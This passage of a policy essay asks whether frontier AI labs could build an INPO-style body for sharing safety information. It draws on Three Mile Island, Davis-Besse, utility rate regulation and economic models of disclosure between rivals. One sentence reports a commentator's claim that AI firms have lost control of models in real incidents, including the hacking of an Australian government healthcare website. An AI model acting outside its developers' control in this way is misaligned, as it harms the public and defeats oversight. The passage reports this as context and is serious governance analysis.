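# Competition and the Sharing of Safety Information: Nuclear Utilities and Frontier AI Labs

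## What do nuclear utilities share through INPO, and why might AI labs be unable to copy them?

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a nonprofit organisation through which the companies that run America's nuclear power plants inspect one another's plants and share lessons from what went wrong. The companies founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

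Several writers on AI governance want frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, to set up a body similar to INPO. The main objection is that nuclear utilities could be open because they did not compete for customers, whereas AI labs compete hard and guard their methods. The strength of that objection depends on what INPO's members share, why they agreed to share it, and what a lab would lose by being equally open.

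### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

Early on 28 March 1979 the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's Unit 2 stopped. The reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to let off the rising pressure. The valve then failed to close. Nothing on the instruments revealed this to the operators, and so much cooling water drained away that the core, which goes on giving off heat after a shutdown, suffered severe damage. The World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident* names poor control-room instruments and inadequate emergency training as the root causes. It was the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, although the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission,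 the federal regulator.)

A similar failure had happened eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators there wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling, apparently because a rising water level in one part of the system misled them. Luckily, the plant was running at only 9 percent of its power, and about twenty minutes later they closed a second valve that stopped the leak. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found in 1979 that both had disregarded several warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such an event. It also found a serious lack of communication about safety within and among the companies that built and ran Three Mile Island. Engineers call reports of failures, near misses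 and fixes at working plants "operating experience". Davis-Besse had produced valuable operating experience with little harm, but Three Mile Island's operators did not benefit from it.

The Commission recommended stricter federal standards and told the industry to set and police its own. The utilities created INPO two months later.

### What a member gives up

The federal inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill examined INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling and described its methods in detail. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) counted 26 utilities running 104 reactors at 66 sites. The other figures below also date from about that time.

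INPO inspects every site once every 24 months in what the industry calls a peer evaluation. A team has about 20 members. A third are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are utility employees on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are lent for that one inspection by utilities other than the one under review. The team spends two weeks reviewing data the plant sent in advance, two weeks on site, and one or two weeks writing up the results and discussing them with INPO's president. It examines operations, maintenance and engineering, watches crews in simulator exercises, and judges how well the plant finds and corrects its own faults. The plant then states in writing how it will address each problem the team found.

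If a lesson could help other plants, INPO removes the site's name and posts the lesson on a private online portal. Grades are shared with the names included. Once a year, usually in November, INPO's president holds a meeting for chief executives only and tells them each site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, another 40 to 50 percent a 2, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose site gets a 4 has to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 means the plant shuts down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner afterwards for everyone at the conference, INPO names only the sites that earned a 1.

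INPO's confidentiality rules protect a member from outsiders much more than from other members. INPO keeps a plant's assessment from the press and the public, though it does alert the NRC to serious problems at a particular plant. But engineers from other utilities spend two weeks inside the plant, and those utilities' chief executives hear its grade. The rules therefore mainly limit the harm that disclosure can cause through lawsuits, regulatory action or bad publicity. They do far less to prevent a firm from losing profit because a rival learned something useful, which is the main concern for AI labs.

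Insurance also gives plant owners a financial reason to stay in INPO and earn good grades. Owners insure against damage and outages through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges less for sites with top INPO grades. It also requires each owner to belong to INPO or prove that it has equivalent oversight. As of 2011, no owner had ever left INPO.

INPO had to earn its authority. From December 1984 its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. More inspections and sterner letters followed, and eventually the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. In this case, a regulator backed up the peer pressure. Trout (2025) writes in *When Does Regulation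 by Insurance Work?* that, more generally, the NRC's power to revoke a licence remains the last resort when pressure from other utilities fails to move a delinquent one.

INPO's effect on safety is hard to isolate because the NRC tightened its own oversight after the same accident. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following three decades, and *Changing Business as Usual* partly credits INPO. The same chapter reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained that INPO had not inspected some plants rigorously enough and that an inspector paid by the industry has a conflict of interest. The depth of INPO's inspections is less disputed. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho in 2026 that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does."

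### Hostages of each other

The usual explanation for why utilities accept INPO's scrutiny is that they share a reputation, so one utility's accident can damage public trust in the whole industry. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this idea. Few members of the public can tell a well-run reactor from a badly run one, so an accident at a careless utility can bring lost trust and stricter rules for careful ones too. The effect can also reach other countries. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany went on to close all its reactors, and an expected revival of nuclear building in the United States stalled. Utilities therefore have good reason to want their own staff to help inspect the country's worst plant.

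But shared reputation does not always favour openness. Trout treats it as a public good, which means a firm can skimp on precautions and still benefit from the reputation that the others have earned. It can also give firms a reason to stay silent. After the accident, the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damning information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners wanted no more of it made public and pressured the two sides, which abruptly settled. Concern for the industry's reputation therefore led plant owners to keep its failings out of court even as it was teaching them to be frank with one another in private.

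### The case for an AI version

Scholars have often drawn on nuclear history to think about AI, but mostly on the history of weapons and treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 such works and found that those on domestic safety regulation, the category INPO belongs to, are relatively new and fairly optimistic.

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) drew four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. Their argument rests mainly on expertise. They say that consortia of companies were key to improving safety in both industries, and that AI companies also have the knowledge and resources to deal with emerging risks. They made five recommendations to AI consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and two to national regulators.

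Trout bases the case on reputation instead. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and the article recommends compulsory insurance, preferably through a mutual.) The AI accidents that many experts fear would, like Three Mile Island, be rare, severe and heavily publicised. The public is already pessimistic about AI, and the whole industry would bear the damage. Even well-meaning developers would have reason to compare their judgments, because of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If many people each decide separately whether to do something risky, the most optimistic will probably go ahead, and the more people there are, the more likely it is that one has misjudged. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum as the beginning of an INPO for AI but thinks it has a very long way to go, and lists trust between competitors and antitrust law among the obstacles.

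By October 2026 the comparison had reached the popular press. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj wrote that the largest AI firms increasingly understand that they are hostages of one another, and suggested they follow the nuclear industry's example of self-regulation. Bhardwaj argued that the matter is urgent because AI firms have already lost control of their models in real incidents, such as the hacking of a government healthcare website in Australia, and could lose credibility and face legal consequences if they wait.

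The phrase has since gained a second meaning. In Rees's account, utilities were hostages because one company's accident would discredit the rest. Bhardwaj has that danger in mind too, but also describes the danger that if one AI firm pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel compelled to follow. Nuclear utilities in 1979 were not in this kind of race, since a utility that cut corners in Pennsylvania put no pressure on one in Georgia to do the same. The race among AI firms is part of why an AI INPO looks urgent, but it might also make one impossible.

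### The objection

At full strength the objection runs as follows.

1. In 1979 an American utility was a rate-regulated monopoly. It alone served its territory, at prices a state commission set, and no other nuclear utility could take its customers.
2. Nothing it told the others could therefore lose it any sales. The competitive cost of disclosure was close to zero.
3. Each utility stood to gain from preventing the next accident, wherever it might happen, and had almost nothing to lose by being frank with the others. That is why INPO worked.
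4. AI labs sell similar products to the same customers, and their lead over one another consists largely of secret methods. Frankness would cost them dearly, so they will hold back whatever matters most.

In an INPO-style inspection of an AI lab, engineers from rival labs would spend two weeks among its staff and records, then return to their employers. American reactors follow a small number of known designs, so a visiting engineer could learn few secrets. At an AI lab, an honest account of why a model misbehaved may have to describe how the lab trained it, and a fix that makes a model more reliable also makes it a better product. According to Trout, economists consistently find that knowledge leaks to competitors more readily when a firm's assets are intangible, as algorithms are. The lab that discloses information bears the whole loss from doing so, while all labs benefit from the industry's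 safer reputation. Many developers are also startups running at enormous losses, and falling behind is a more immediate threat to them than a rare catastrophe.

Few people dispute that the labs compete. Shishene Jing cites the economist Jason Furman's description of the language model market as "fiercely competitive", but warns that investments and partnerships among the largest companies may be weakening their incentive to compete.

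The link between monopoly and openness is weaker. Utilities had monopolies well before 1979, yet Rees describes each of them in those years as behaving like an "island unto itself". The Davis-Besse incident happened in that period. The absence of competition clearly did not make utilities share, since they started only after the 1979 accident. A narrower form of the objection survives, which is that INPO needed monopoly to work even though the accident prompted its creation. If so, an AI catastrophe would not be enough to produce an AI INPO, because the labs would still be rivals afterward.

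Newcomers to nuclear power are showing some of the reluctance that the objection predicts. Camacho reported that by April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, many of them startups, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. But none of the companies that answered mentioned rivals learning their secrets. One said that it was too early to commit and that fitting INPO's model to smaller reactors raised questions. Young commercial firms can dislike outside inspection for reasons unrelated to competitors.

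Better evidence exists for different parts of the argument. The way state commissions set prices in 1979 shows whether openness cost a utility as little as the objection supposes. Economists' models of disclosure can settle whether a firm with something to lose will always stay silent or only under certain conditions. The most direct test of whether sharing required monopoly is restructuring, which from the 1990s made many American plants sell their electricity in competitive markets. It introduced competition while the reactors and INPO stayed the same, so if the objection is right, sharing should have suffered. Airlines compete for passengers, so they can show whether rivals ever share safety data on a large scale. Offshore oil companies are also rivals, and their experience can show whether such an industry can copy INPO. After 2010 they received official advice to build their own version,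 along with a warning that fears for proprietary information might get in the way. Only AI labs' own conduct can confirm the claim that they will hold back the information that matters.

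## How little did openness cost a nuclear utility in 1979?

In 1979, state commissions set utilities' prices through rate-of-return regulation, so a utility lost almost nothing to other utilities by telling them about its failures. But it could lose a great deal if commissions, regulators or courts also learned of those failures.

### How a commission set prices

In a hearing known as a rate case, the commission worked out how much money the utility needed to collect from its customers each year. In simplified form:

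Required revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (permitted return × capital invested)

Operating costs include fuel, wages and repairs. Depreciation gradually repays the owners for plant that is wearing out. The capital invested, or "rate base", is the value of the plant still in service, and the permitted return on it pays lenders and shareholders. The average price is the required revenue divided by expected sales.

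Suppose a utility in Pennsylvania and another in Georgia each have $1 billion of capital invested, are permitted a 10 percent return on it, and sell 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The Pennsylvania utility tells the Georgia utility how to prevent a pump failure that has been costing the Georgia utility $10 million a year in repairs.

| Millions of dollars a year | Pennsylvania, before and after | Georgia, before | Georgia, after its next rate case |
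|---|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | 300 | 300 | 290 |
| Depreciation | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Taxes | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Permitted return | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Required revenue | 500 | 500 | 490 |
| Price per kilowatt-hour | 5.0 cents | 5.0 cents | 4.9 cents |

Pennsylvania's customers can't buy from Georgia, so Pennsylvania sells as much as before at the same price. If the two companies sold to the same customers, Georgia could charge 4.9 cents and Pennsylvania would have to match it. Having helped Georgia would then cost Pennsylvania $10 million a year, a tenth of its return.

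Helping was cheap in other ways too. The time Pennsylvania's engineers spent advising Georgia would normally count as an operating cost, which customers pay. If the fix required $20 million of new equipment, Georgia could ask to add the equipment to its rate base and earn another $2 million a year on it.

The rate regulation that made lessons cheap to give away also made them less valuable to receive, so Georgia had little reason to ask for help. Prices stay fixed between rate cases, so Georgia's owners would keep the $10 million a year at first. At the next case, the commission would cut the required revenue, and the saving would go to customers. A company in a competitive market can keep such a saving until its rivals catch up.

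### Where utilities did compete

A utility's monopoly was not complete, because it could lose a whole town that set up its own electricity system. Some towns did this when the utility's franchise expired. Otter Tail Power, a utility in Minnesota and the Dakotas, tried to stop them by refusing to sell them wholesale power or to carry power from other suppliers over its lines. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled that this broke antitrust law, and that federal regulation of the industry did not exempt the company.

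Wholesale sales were a small part of the business for the owners of Three Mile Island. Three subsidiaries of General Public Utilities (GPU) owned the plant, and Metropolitan Edison had the largest share. Only about 2 percent of Metropolitan Edison's business was wholesale, according to newspaper stories collected in *Island Updates* (1983), the newsletter of the local anti-nuclear group Three Mile Island Alert. The company had not asked these customers for a higher base rate in four years, because after the accident it was busy with its retail business. Only a supplier with access to connecting power lines could take a town's business away, so a utility in Georgia was no threat to one in Pennsylvania.

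Commissions could also compare utilities with one another. If Georgia's price fell to 4.9 cents, Pennsylvania's commission might ask why its own utility still needed 5. Manufacturers also compared prices when choosing where to build. In December 1982 a reader of the *York Daily Record* complained about the argument that the area could attract industry again now that neighbouring utilities' prices had caught up with Metropolitan Edison's. A utility thus had some reason to want others' costs to stay high, but probably a weak one, since fuel, taxes and the age of the plants affected prices far more than any single lesson about equipment such as a pump.

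The companies that built the reactors competed more directly. Westinghouse, General Electric, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox sold rival designs to the same utilities, so a manufacturer that admitted a defect could lose orders and face claims from existing customers. By the mid-1990s utilities had sued Westinghouse at least 14 times over allegedly defective steam generators, according to Public Citizen's *Public Interest Groups Reach Settlement to Unseal Court Documents*, and Westinghouse had persuaded courts to seal the documents. In a case brought by the utility Duquesne, the companies agreed to release more than 400 exhibits only after advocacy groups asked the court to make them public.

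Much of what a utility knew about its reactor came from the manufacturer, so two utilities with nothing to hide from each other might still both depend on a company that had secrets to keep.

### What frankness could cost

A commission could refuse to let a utility charge customers for spending the commission judged imprudent, and it could remove from the rate base a plant that no longer served them. A written admission that managers had known about a fault would be useful evidence of imprudence.

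After the accident, Pennsylvania's commission took both Three Mile Island reactors out of the rate base. If the Pennsylvania utility in the example had a $300 million plant removed from its rate base, it would lose $30 million a year in permitted return, three times what Georgia saved by fixing its pumps.

The commission also helped decide who would pay for the cleanup, which GPU estimated in February 1983 at $975 million. Metropolitan Edison had just asked for a rate increase that would, among other things, raise its customers' contribution to $25 million. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for private utilities, asked its members to give $150 million over six years and hoped that commissions would let them charge it to customers. If the commissions refused, the companies might have to ask shareholders for the money, and the shareholders could resist. *PaPUC approves GPU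 rate settlement* describes an earlier settlement between GPU and the commission, reached after a year of brinkmanship, that set aside revenue from restarting the undamaged reactor to clean up the damaged one.

The federal regulator, the NRC, could do even more damage. Unit 1, the undamaged reactor, was closed for refuelling on the day of the accident, and the NRC ordered it to stay closed. In December 1982 the NRC was still putting off deciding whether to let it restart. An NRC spokesman mentioned leaking steam generator tubes, cheating on operators' exams, and a court order to consider the psychological stress on people living nearby. Unit 1 did not restart until 1985. Meanwhile one of its owners, Pennsylvania Electric, asked to charge customers another $75 million a year because it was without the reactor's power.

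One plant's problems could also lead the regulator to question others. In January 1983 GPU told the NRC that the doubts about Unit 1's emergency cooling applied equally to several plants of similar design that were still running. GPU meant this as a reason to let Unit 1 restart, but the NRC could also have taken it as a reason to examine the other plants more closely. Utilities with plants of a common design therefore had reason to worry about what the others told the regulator.

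Lawsuits by members of the public were a smaller threat, because insurance covered most of the cost. In 1981 insurers provided $25 million to settle claims from people and businesses within 25 miles of the plant. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, each plant carries commercial insurance, and if an accident's damages exceed that coverage, all nuclear utilities contribute to a shared second layer. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *TMI Plaintiffs Can Seek Damages* reports that GPU expected its remaining liabilities to stay within those two layers.

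Insurance did not protect the utility from criminal charges. Metropolitan Edison faced felony charges for falsifying records of Unit 2's coolant leak rate before the accident, the subject of Three Mile Island Alert's *Three Mile Island Falsified Reactor Coolant Leak Rates*. The NRC limited how much coolant a reactor could leak and keep running, and the falsified records hid the leak from the regulator. Rivals would have gained nothing from knowing about the leak.

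### The suit against Babcock & Wilcox

GPU sued Babcock & Wilcox for $4 billion, arguing that the company had failed to tell it about what had happened at Davis-Besse and that the information could have prevented the accident. Babcock & Wilcox replied that GPU's negligence was the main cause. The suit gave each side a strong reason to show what the other had known and ignored.

The result was embarrassing for both. An April 1983 article on the suit in *The American Lawyer*, quoted by Three Mile Island Alert, reported that the plant's operations chief had had someone else take his licensing exam, and that his superiors sent the exam result to the NRC after finding out.

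By then the companies had settled, in January 1983, after almost three months of trial. Babcock & Wilcox agreed to give GPU rebates of up to $37 million on equipment and services over ten years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983). The rebates, which GPU could collect only by continuing to buy from Babcock & Wilcox, came to less than 1 percent of what GPU had demanded.

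In a joint statement, the companies said that neither had proved the other to be the cause and that continuing would cost too much. Trout's account of pressure from other plant owners rests on a *Washington Post* article from the following month. Both accounts could be true, since companies that had given in to such pressure would probably not have announced it. The danger was that the public and the authorities would see the evidence, and neither account mentions any fear that another utility might profit from it.

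GPU also sued the NRC for $4 billion, claiming the agency had approved a design with a faulty valve and failed to warn the plant about Davis-Besse. The NRC's lawyers answered that its job was to set minimum safety standards and it owed the industry no such warning. In *General Public Utilities Corp. v. United States*, Judge Troutman (1982) refused to dismiss the case. He found that the NRC had taken on some duty to monitor what happened at plants and pass on warnings, but he let the government appeal. An appeals court ended the suit in 1984, ruling that the law protects agencies from liability for policy judgments of this kind.

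### The warning from Davis-Besse

Both suits turned on what had happened at Davis-Besse, near Toledo in Ohio, on 24 September 1977. The incident unfolded as follows.

1. A false signal partly tripped a system that protects against broken steam and feedwater pipes, and a steam generator lost its supply of water.
2. The steam generator could no longer carry heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's coolant grew hotter and expanded. The pressure rose until a relief valve opened to let off steam.
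3. The valve stayed open, because a relay that should have closed it was missing from its control circuit.
4. Over about 21 minutes the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch.
5. Emergency pumps began to add water. But as the pressure dropped, some of the coolant boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, the tank beneath the relief valve. The gauge on that tank showed a rising level even though the system as a whole was losing water.
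6. The operators took the rising level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, and they stopped the emergency pumps.
7. They eventually realised that the relief valve was open and closed a second valve behind it.

The accident at Three Mile Island began in almost exactly the same way, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. But their reactor was running at nearly full power, so its core gave off far more heat, and they took more than two hours to close the second valve. Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, later defended them in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. Operators in those days learned to avoid letting the pressurizer fill with water, and at both plants that training led them to do the wrong thing.

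The Davis-Besse incident was public. The NRC described the stuck valve and the fall in pressure in a notice, under the heading of valve malfunctions. A later NRC study of incidents that could have led to serious accidents listed the component involved as a valve and the cause as a missing relay. Both descriptions were accurate, but an engineer at another plant might have learned from them only to check a relay. The more important lesson was that a gauge could mislead trained operators into turning off the water that was keeping the reactor safe.

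Several people had worked this out before March 1979. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out the danger of operator error. The next month an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo urging that operators keep the emergency pumps running until they were sure the core was covered. He warned that the same event at full power could have damaged the fuel. The company's customer service department worried that the new instructions might lead to the whole system filling with water, and nobody settled the question before the accident. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, also analysed the misleading water level, and Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both received his work. The President's Commission found that none of these warnings reached the utilities that needed them.

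In the last and most telling case, a utility's own engineer had spotted the danger, but his warning went only to the manufacturer and the regulator. No industry body was responsible for passing it on to other utilities. Rees, who drew on well over a hundred interviews, found that utilities across the industry were isolated from one another in this way, and that safety practices were appalling.

Competition between utilities can't explain this failure, though competition between manufacturers might explain some of it. Babcock & Wilcox had commercial reasons not to disclose a weakness in its reactors, but the memos look more like those of a company that couldn't decide what to do than one that had decided to keep quiet.

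### What monopoly explains

Before 1979 the utilities also had a regulator, the NRC, that collected reports of incidents. Their liability insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, made a real effort to monitor the plants, according to Trout. A 1975 change to the Price-Anderson Act required every operator to help pay for a large accident at any other operator's plant. Each utility therefore had a financial stake in the others' safety, but they still did not set up a way to warn one another.

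One reason may be that utilities paid into the shared fund only after an accident, so another utility's carelessness cost them nothing until then. Three Mile Island made the danger much harder to ignore and made stricter regulation a real possibility. Trout notes an argument that the industry's efforts to police itself depend on the continuing threat of stricter regulation.

After the accident, plant owners also set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Trout compares it with American Nuclear Insurers, which had outside shareholders, and infers that mutuals are better at problems an industry has to solve together. The mutual gave a discount for good INPO grades, but rate regulation probably weakened its effect. Premiums are an operating cost, so customers would eventually pay most of any increase unless the commission called it imprudent. The mutual's membership rule had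 a stronger effect, because a utility that left INPO could lose its cover and then face a loss as large as GPU's.

Because utilities were monopolies, they could accept inspectors from other companies without worrying about sales. That doesn't explain why they wanted to, and the objection is wrong that they had almost nothing to lose. A frank report could cost a utility its permitted return or help keep its reactor closed, which is why INPO's promise of confidentiality mattered so much. An AI lab would face those risks too, as well as the risk of helping a rival. The events of 1979 can't show how much that extra risk matters, because no nuclear utility faced it until plants began to compete in the 1990s.

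## When does it pay a firm to tell its rivals what went wrong?

A firm gains by telling its rivals about a failure when helping to prevent accidents and learning from its rivals in return are worth more to it than the lawsuits and lost sales that may follow. Economists have mostly studied these effects one at a time. A single inequality can combine them and show how much of the answer depends on rivalry.

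### Weighing the costs and benefits

The inequality below is an illustration, not an established formula. A firm gains by disclosing a failure if

g + r > e + s·v

- g is the benefit of preventing an accident at another firm. It equals the fall in the chance of the accident multiplied by what the accident would cost the disclosing firm.
- r is the value of what other firms disclose in return.
- e is the exposure cost, such as lawsuits, regulatory action and bad publicity.
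- v is what rivals gain commercially from the information.
- s is the share of that gain that rivals take from the disclosing firm, so s·v is the competitive cost of disclosure.

Suppose an accident elsewhere would cost the firm $400 million in lost trust and stricter rules, and disclosure makes the accident 1 percentage point less likely. Then g is $4 million. Let r be $3 million, e $2 million and v $20 million.

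| Millions of dollars | g | r | e | s·v | Net gain from disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rivalry (s = 0) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Some rivalry (s = 0.25) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Strong rivalry (s = 0.5) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 10 | −5 |
| Full rivalry (s = 1), much larger shared loss | 200 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 181 |

The case against an AI version of INPO is in the first three rows. A utility with its own territory has an s of about zero, so it gains by telling other utilities what went wrong. An AI lab with the same g, r, e and v stays silent once more than a quarter of its rivals' gains come at its expense (s above 0.25).

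In the last row, the accident would cost the firm $20 billion instead of $400 million. Disclosure now pays easily, even though the firm loses every dollar its rivals gain. With full rivalry, disclosure breaks even when g is $19 million, which corresponds to an accident that would cost the firm $1.9 billion. Competition can therefore lead a firm to keep quiet about small hazards but still leave it good reason to disclose very large ones.

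A firm that acts only in its own interest will still share too little. If nine other firms would each lose $400 million in the accident, disclosure is worth another $36 million to them, but the disclosing firm doesn't count that benefit or the reduced harm to the public.

In principle, rivals could pay for the information. In the third row the discloser loses $5 million while its rivals gain $20 million, so any payment between those amounts would leave both sides better off. But a buyer can't judge what a failure report is worth until it knows the contents, and then it no longer needs to pay. Firms that want something in return usually have to accept a later favour instead of money.

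### What rivals give in return

Steelmakers have exchanged favours of this kind on a large scale. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) is based on answers from managers at 11 American steel firms about whether they shared technical know-how. The firms ran minimills, which melt scrap steel in electric furnaces. The sample consisted of the four largest producers, six others picked at random, and Quanex, which people in the industry had described as unusual.

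All the firms except Quanex said that they routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some had trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help it set up unfamiliar equipment. The interviews were the only evidence of this, but managers at different firms independently gave detailed and very similar accounts.

Typically, an engineer with a problem called someone at another company who might already have solved it. The second engineer refused if the answer was vital to their own company's competitive position, but helped if it was merely useful and the caller seemed able to return the favour. Nobody kept formal accounts, but firms avoided partners with nothing to offer. A manager at Chaparral, one of the most technically advanced producers, said it didn't let companies into its plant if they wouldn't let Chaparral into theirs.

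Von Hippel explains the practice with a model in which two firms each know one thing that the other doesn't. A piece of know-how earns a firm R if both firms have it, and R + ΔR if it alone has it. The table gives the first firm's earnings in symbols and with R = 3 and ΔR = 1.

| | The other firm shares | The other firm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| The firm shares | 2R = 6 | R = 3 |
| The firm stays silent | 2R + ΔR = 7 | R + ΔR = 4 |

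In any single exchange, each firm does best by taking its rival's information without sharing its own. But if both withhold, they earn 4 each, and if both share, they earn 6 each. Firms that expect to deal with each other again can keep sharing, because a firm that gives nothing will soon get nothing. Mutual sharing beats mutual silence whenever R, the value of what a firm gets back, is greater than ΔR, the competitive cost of sharing. The inequality g + r > e + s·v reduces to the same condition when there is no accident to prevent and no exposure cost.

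Von Hippel thinks most know-how meets this condition, because a competent firm could work it out alone with some time and money. For example, one aerospace engineer was struggling to make a part precisely from a new composite material, and a colleague at a rival firm willingly explained how. The first engineer's firm had been managing without the answer, although it was wasting a lot of material.

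When exclusive knowledge is worth more, firms guard it. A minor innovation let one minimill roll a shape no other minimill could make, which brought in an extra $140 a ton for several years. Its production staff then explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which ended the advantage and infuriated the sales department.

The value of a secret can also change with time. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally exchanged most know-how freely, but stopped when their firms were about to compete for an important government contract. They shared the same information again once the government had awarded the contract. Shortly before a bid, a rival has no time to develop the know-how itself, so keeping it secret is worth much more. This suggests that AI labs would find it easier to discuss a failure some months afterwards than in the weeks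 before a major release, though labs that release models very often may rarely be far from their next release.

Von Hippel also heard that electric and gas utilities, which served different regions, shared know-how extensively. This anecdotal evidence supports the claim that sharing is easier without rivalry. The inequality may also explain why nuclear utilities shared little before 1979 even though they had no rivals. If a utility thinks a serious accident elsewhere is almost impossible and expects to learn little from the others, g and r are both close to zero, and even a small exposure cost can deter it from sharing.

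Engineers at the minimills could choose whom to help, so they could refuse a dangerous competitor or someone who never helped in return. INPO circulates its lessons to every member. Members of such a body may therefore be tempted to read everyone else's reports and submit few of their own. In that case r gives a firm no reason to disclose, because the firm receives it anyway. Inspections and conditions of membership can restore the link between giving and receiving.

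### When rivals improve on each other's ideas

A firm that tells a rival what went wrong may learn something in return that it could not have found alone. Economists have modelled this as a conversation in which two competitors take turns. Each can think of the next idea only after hearing an honest account of the last one, so a firm that keeps an idea to itself loses any ideas its rival would have built on it.

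Honest conversation breaks down in this model if the rival would have had its ideas anyway. Each firm then does better by misleading the other, since a false report is discovered only after they have finished talking. When the ideas do build on one another, a simple version of the model gives the following condition for honesty:

chance of a further idea × value of each idea relative to the one before ≥ share of customers the firms have in common

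If there is a 50 percent chance of a further idea, and each idea is worth 95 percent as much as the one before, the firms can talk honestly as long as they compete for no more than 47.5 percent of their customers. Whether they can talk honestly therefore depends on how much the other firm can add, as well as on how much they compete.

A firm has more to gain from discussing a failure with a rival when it doesn't yet understand the failure, because a rival that has seen something similar may be able to explain it. If the firm has already diagnosed and fixed the failure, the rival gets a finished solution and has little to add.

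The same theory suggests that valuable ideas will stay within small groups, while rough ones spread further. When two firms have developed an idea through many exchanges, telling a third firm means giving away all of that work for the chance of one more improvement. But an industry-wide safety body is most useful when it gets well-tested lessons to every firm.

### Can competition make sharing more valuable?

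Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, used a model to show that sharing information about computer security brings greater benefits in more competitive industries, which seems to contradict the objection. They were studying the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers that the US government had encouraged industries to set up. In January 2001, 19 leading technology companies announced one for their industry.

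The model has two firms and two stages. First, each firm decides how much to invest in security technology and how much security information to share, from none to all of it. Then each sets its price. Sales depend on both prices:

sales of firm 1 = a − b₁ × (price of firm 1) + b₂ × (price of firm 2) + B

Here a is the initial level of demand, and b₁ measures how much demand for a firm's product falls as its own price rises. The number b₂ measures how readily customers switch between the two products. It is zero when each firm is a local monopolist, and it approaches b₁ as the products become nearly identical. B is the change in demand caused by the firms' security spending and information sharing.

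Sharing has three effects in this model.

1. The other firm spends less on security, because it can avoid technology that has already failed elsewhere.
2. Customers become more confident in the products, so demand rises.
3. Some information may leak and damage the firm that disclosed it. This cost grows with how much the firm shares and falls with how much its rival shares.

The second effect produces the surprising result. When demand rises for both products, both firms can charge more. If customers switch easily, a firm benefits a lot when its rival raises prices, so softer price competition is worth more to it. In the inequality, s can fall below zero because some of the rival's gain comes back to the firm that shared.

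The result depends heavily on customers rewarding the whole industry. That was plausible for the security software companies the paper discusses, whose corporate customers buy protection and can welcome suppliers sharing information about threats. It is less plausible when a lesson lets a rival build a clearly better product and take customers away. The model also has only two firms, whose products always differ somewhat, so neither can win the whole market.

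The incentive to share also depends on what kind of cost the information saves a rival. In the main version of Gal-Or and Ghose's model, sharing reduces a rival's fixed costs. These don't depend on how much the rival sells, so it has no reason to cut its price. When Gal-Or and Ghose let the saving grow with sales, the incentive to share became weaker. A firm therefore risks more by sharing information that lowers a rival's cost per sale than by sharing information that saves the rival one large investment.

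Even where the result holds, it has a drawback for customers, who pay the higher prices. In the model, firms share more and both earn higher profits when they join the sharing centre one after another instead of at the same time, partly because the first firm's commitment leads to what Gal-Or and Ghose call tacit collusion. They also found that a centre run for the benefit of society would have to give firms extra incentives, because firms seeking profit would share less than is best for society.

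Leaks from a reporting body can increase both the harm a firm suffers from exposure and the amount its rivals gain. The paper describes two relevant incidents. In January 2003 a company called NGSS accused CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, of passing details of software flaws to third parties, including possible competitors, and cut its ties with CERT. In the other incident, a hacker intercepted documents from CERT and posted details of a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product to a public mailing list.

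### How much of the loss is shared?

The last row of the first table covers the case where an accident at one firm would be very costly for another. Von Hippel mentions an example, in which rival chemical companies exchanged proprietary information about the hazards of dioxin. Shared reputation can make g large, but several things can make it small or even negative.

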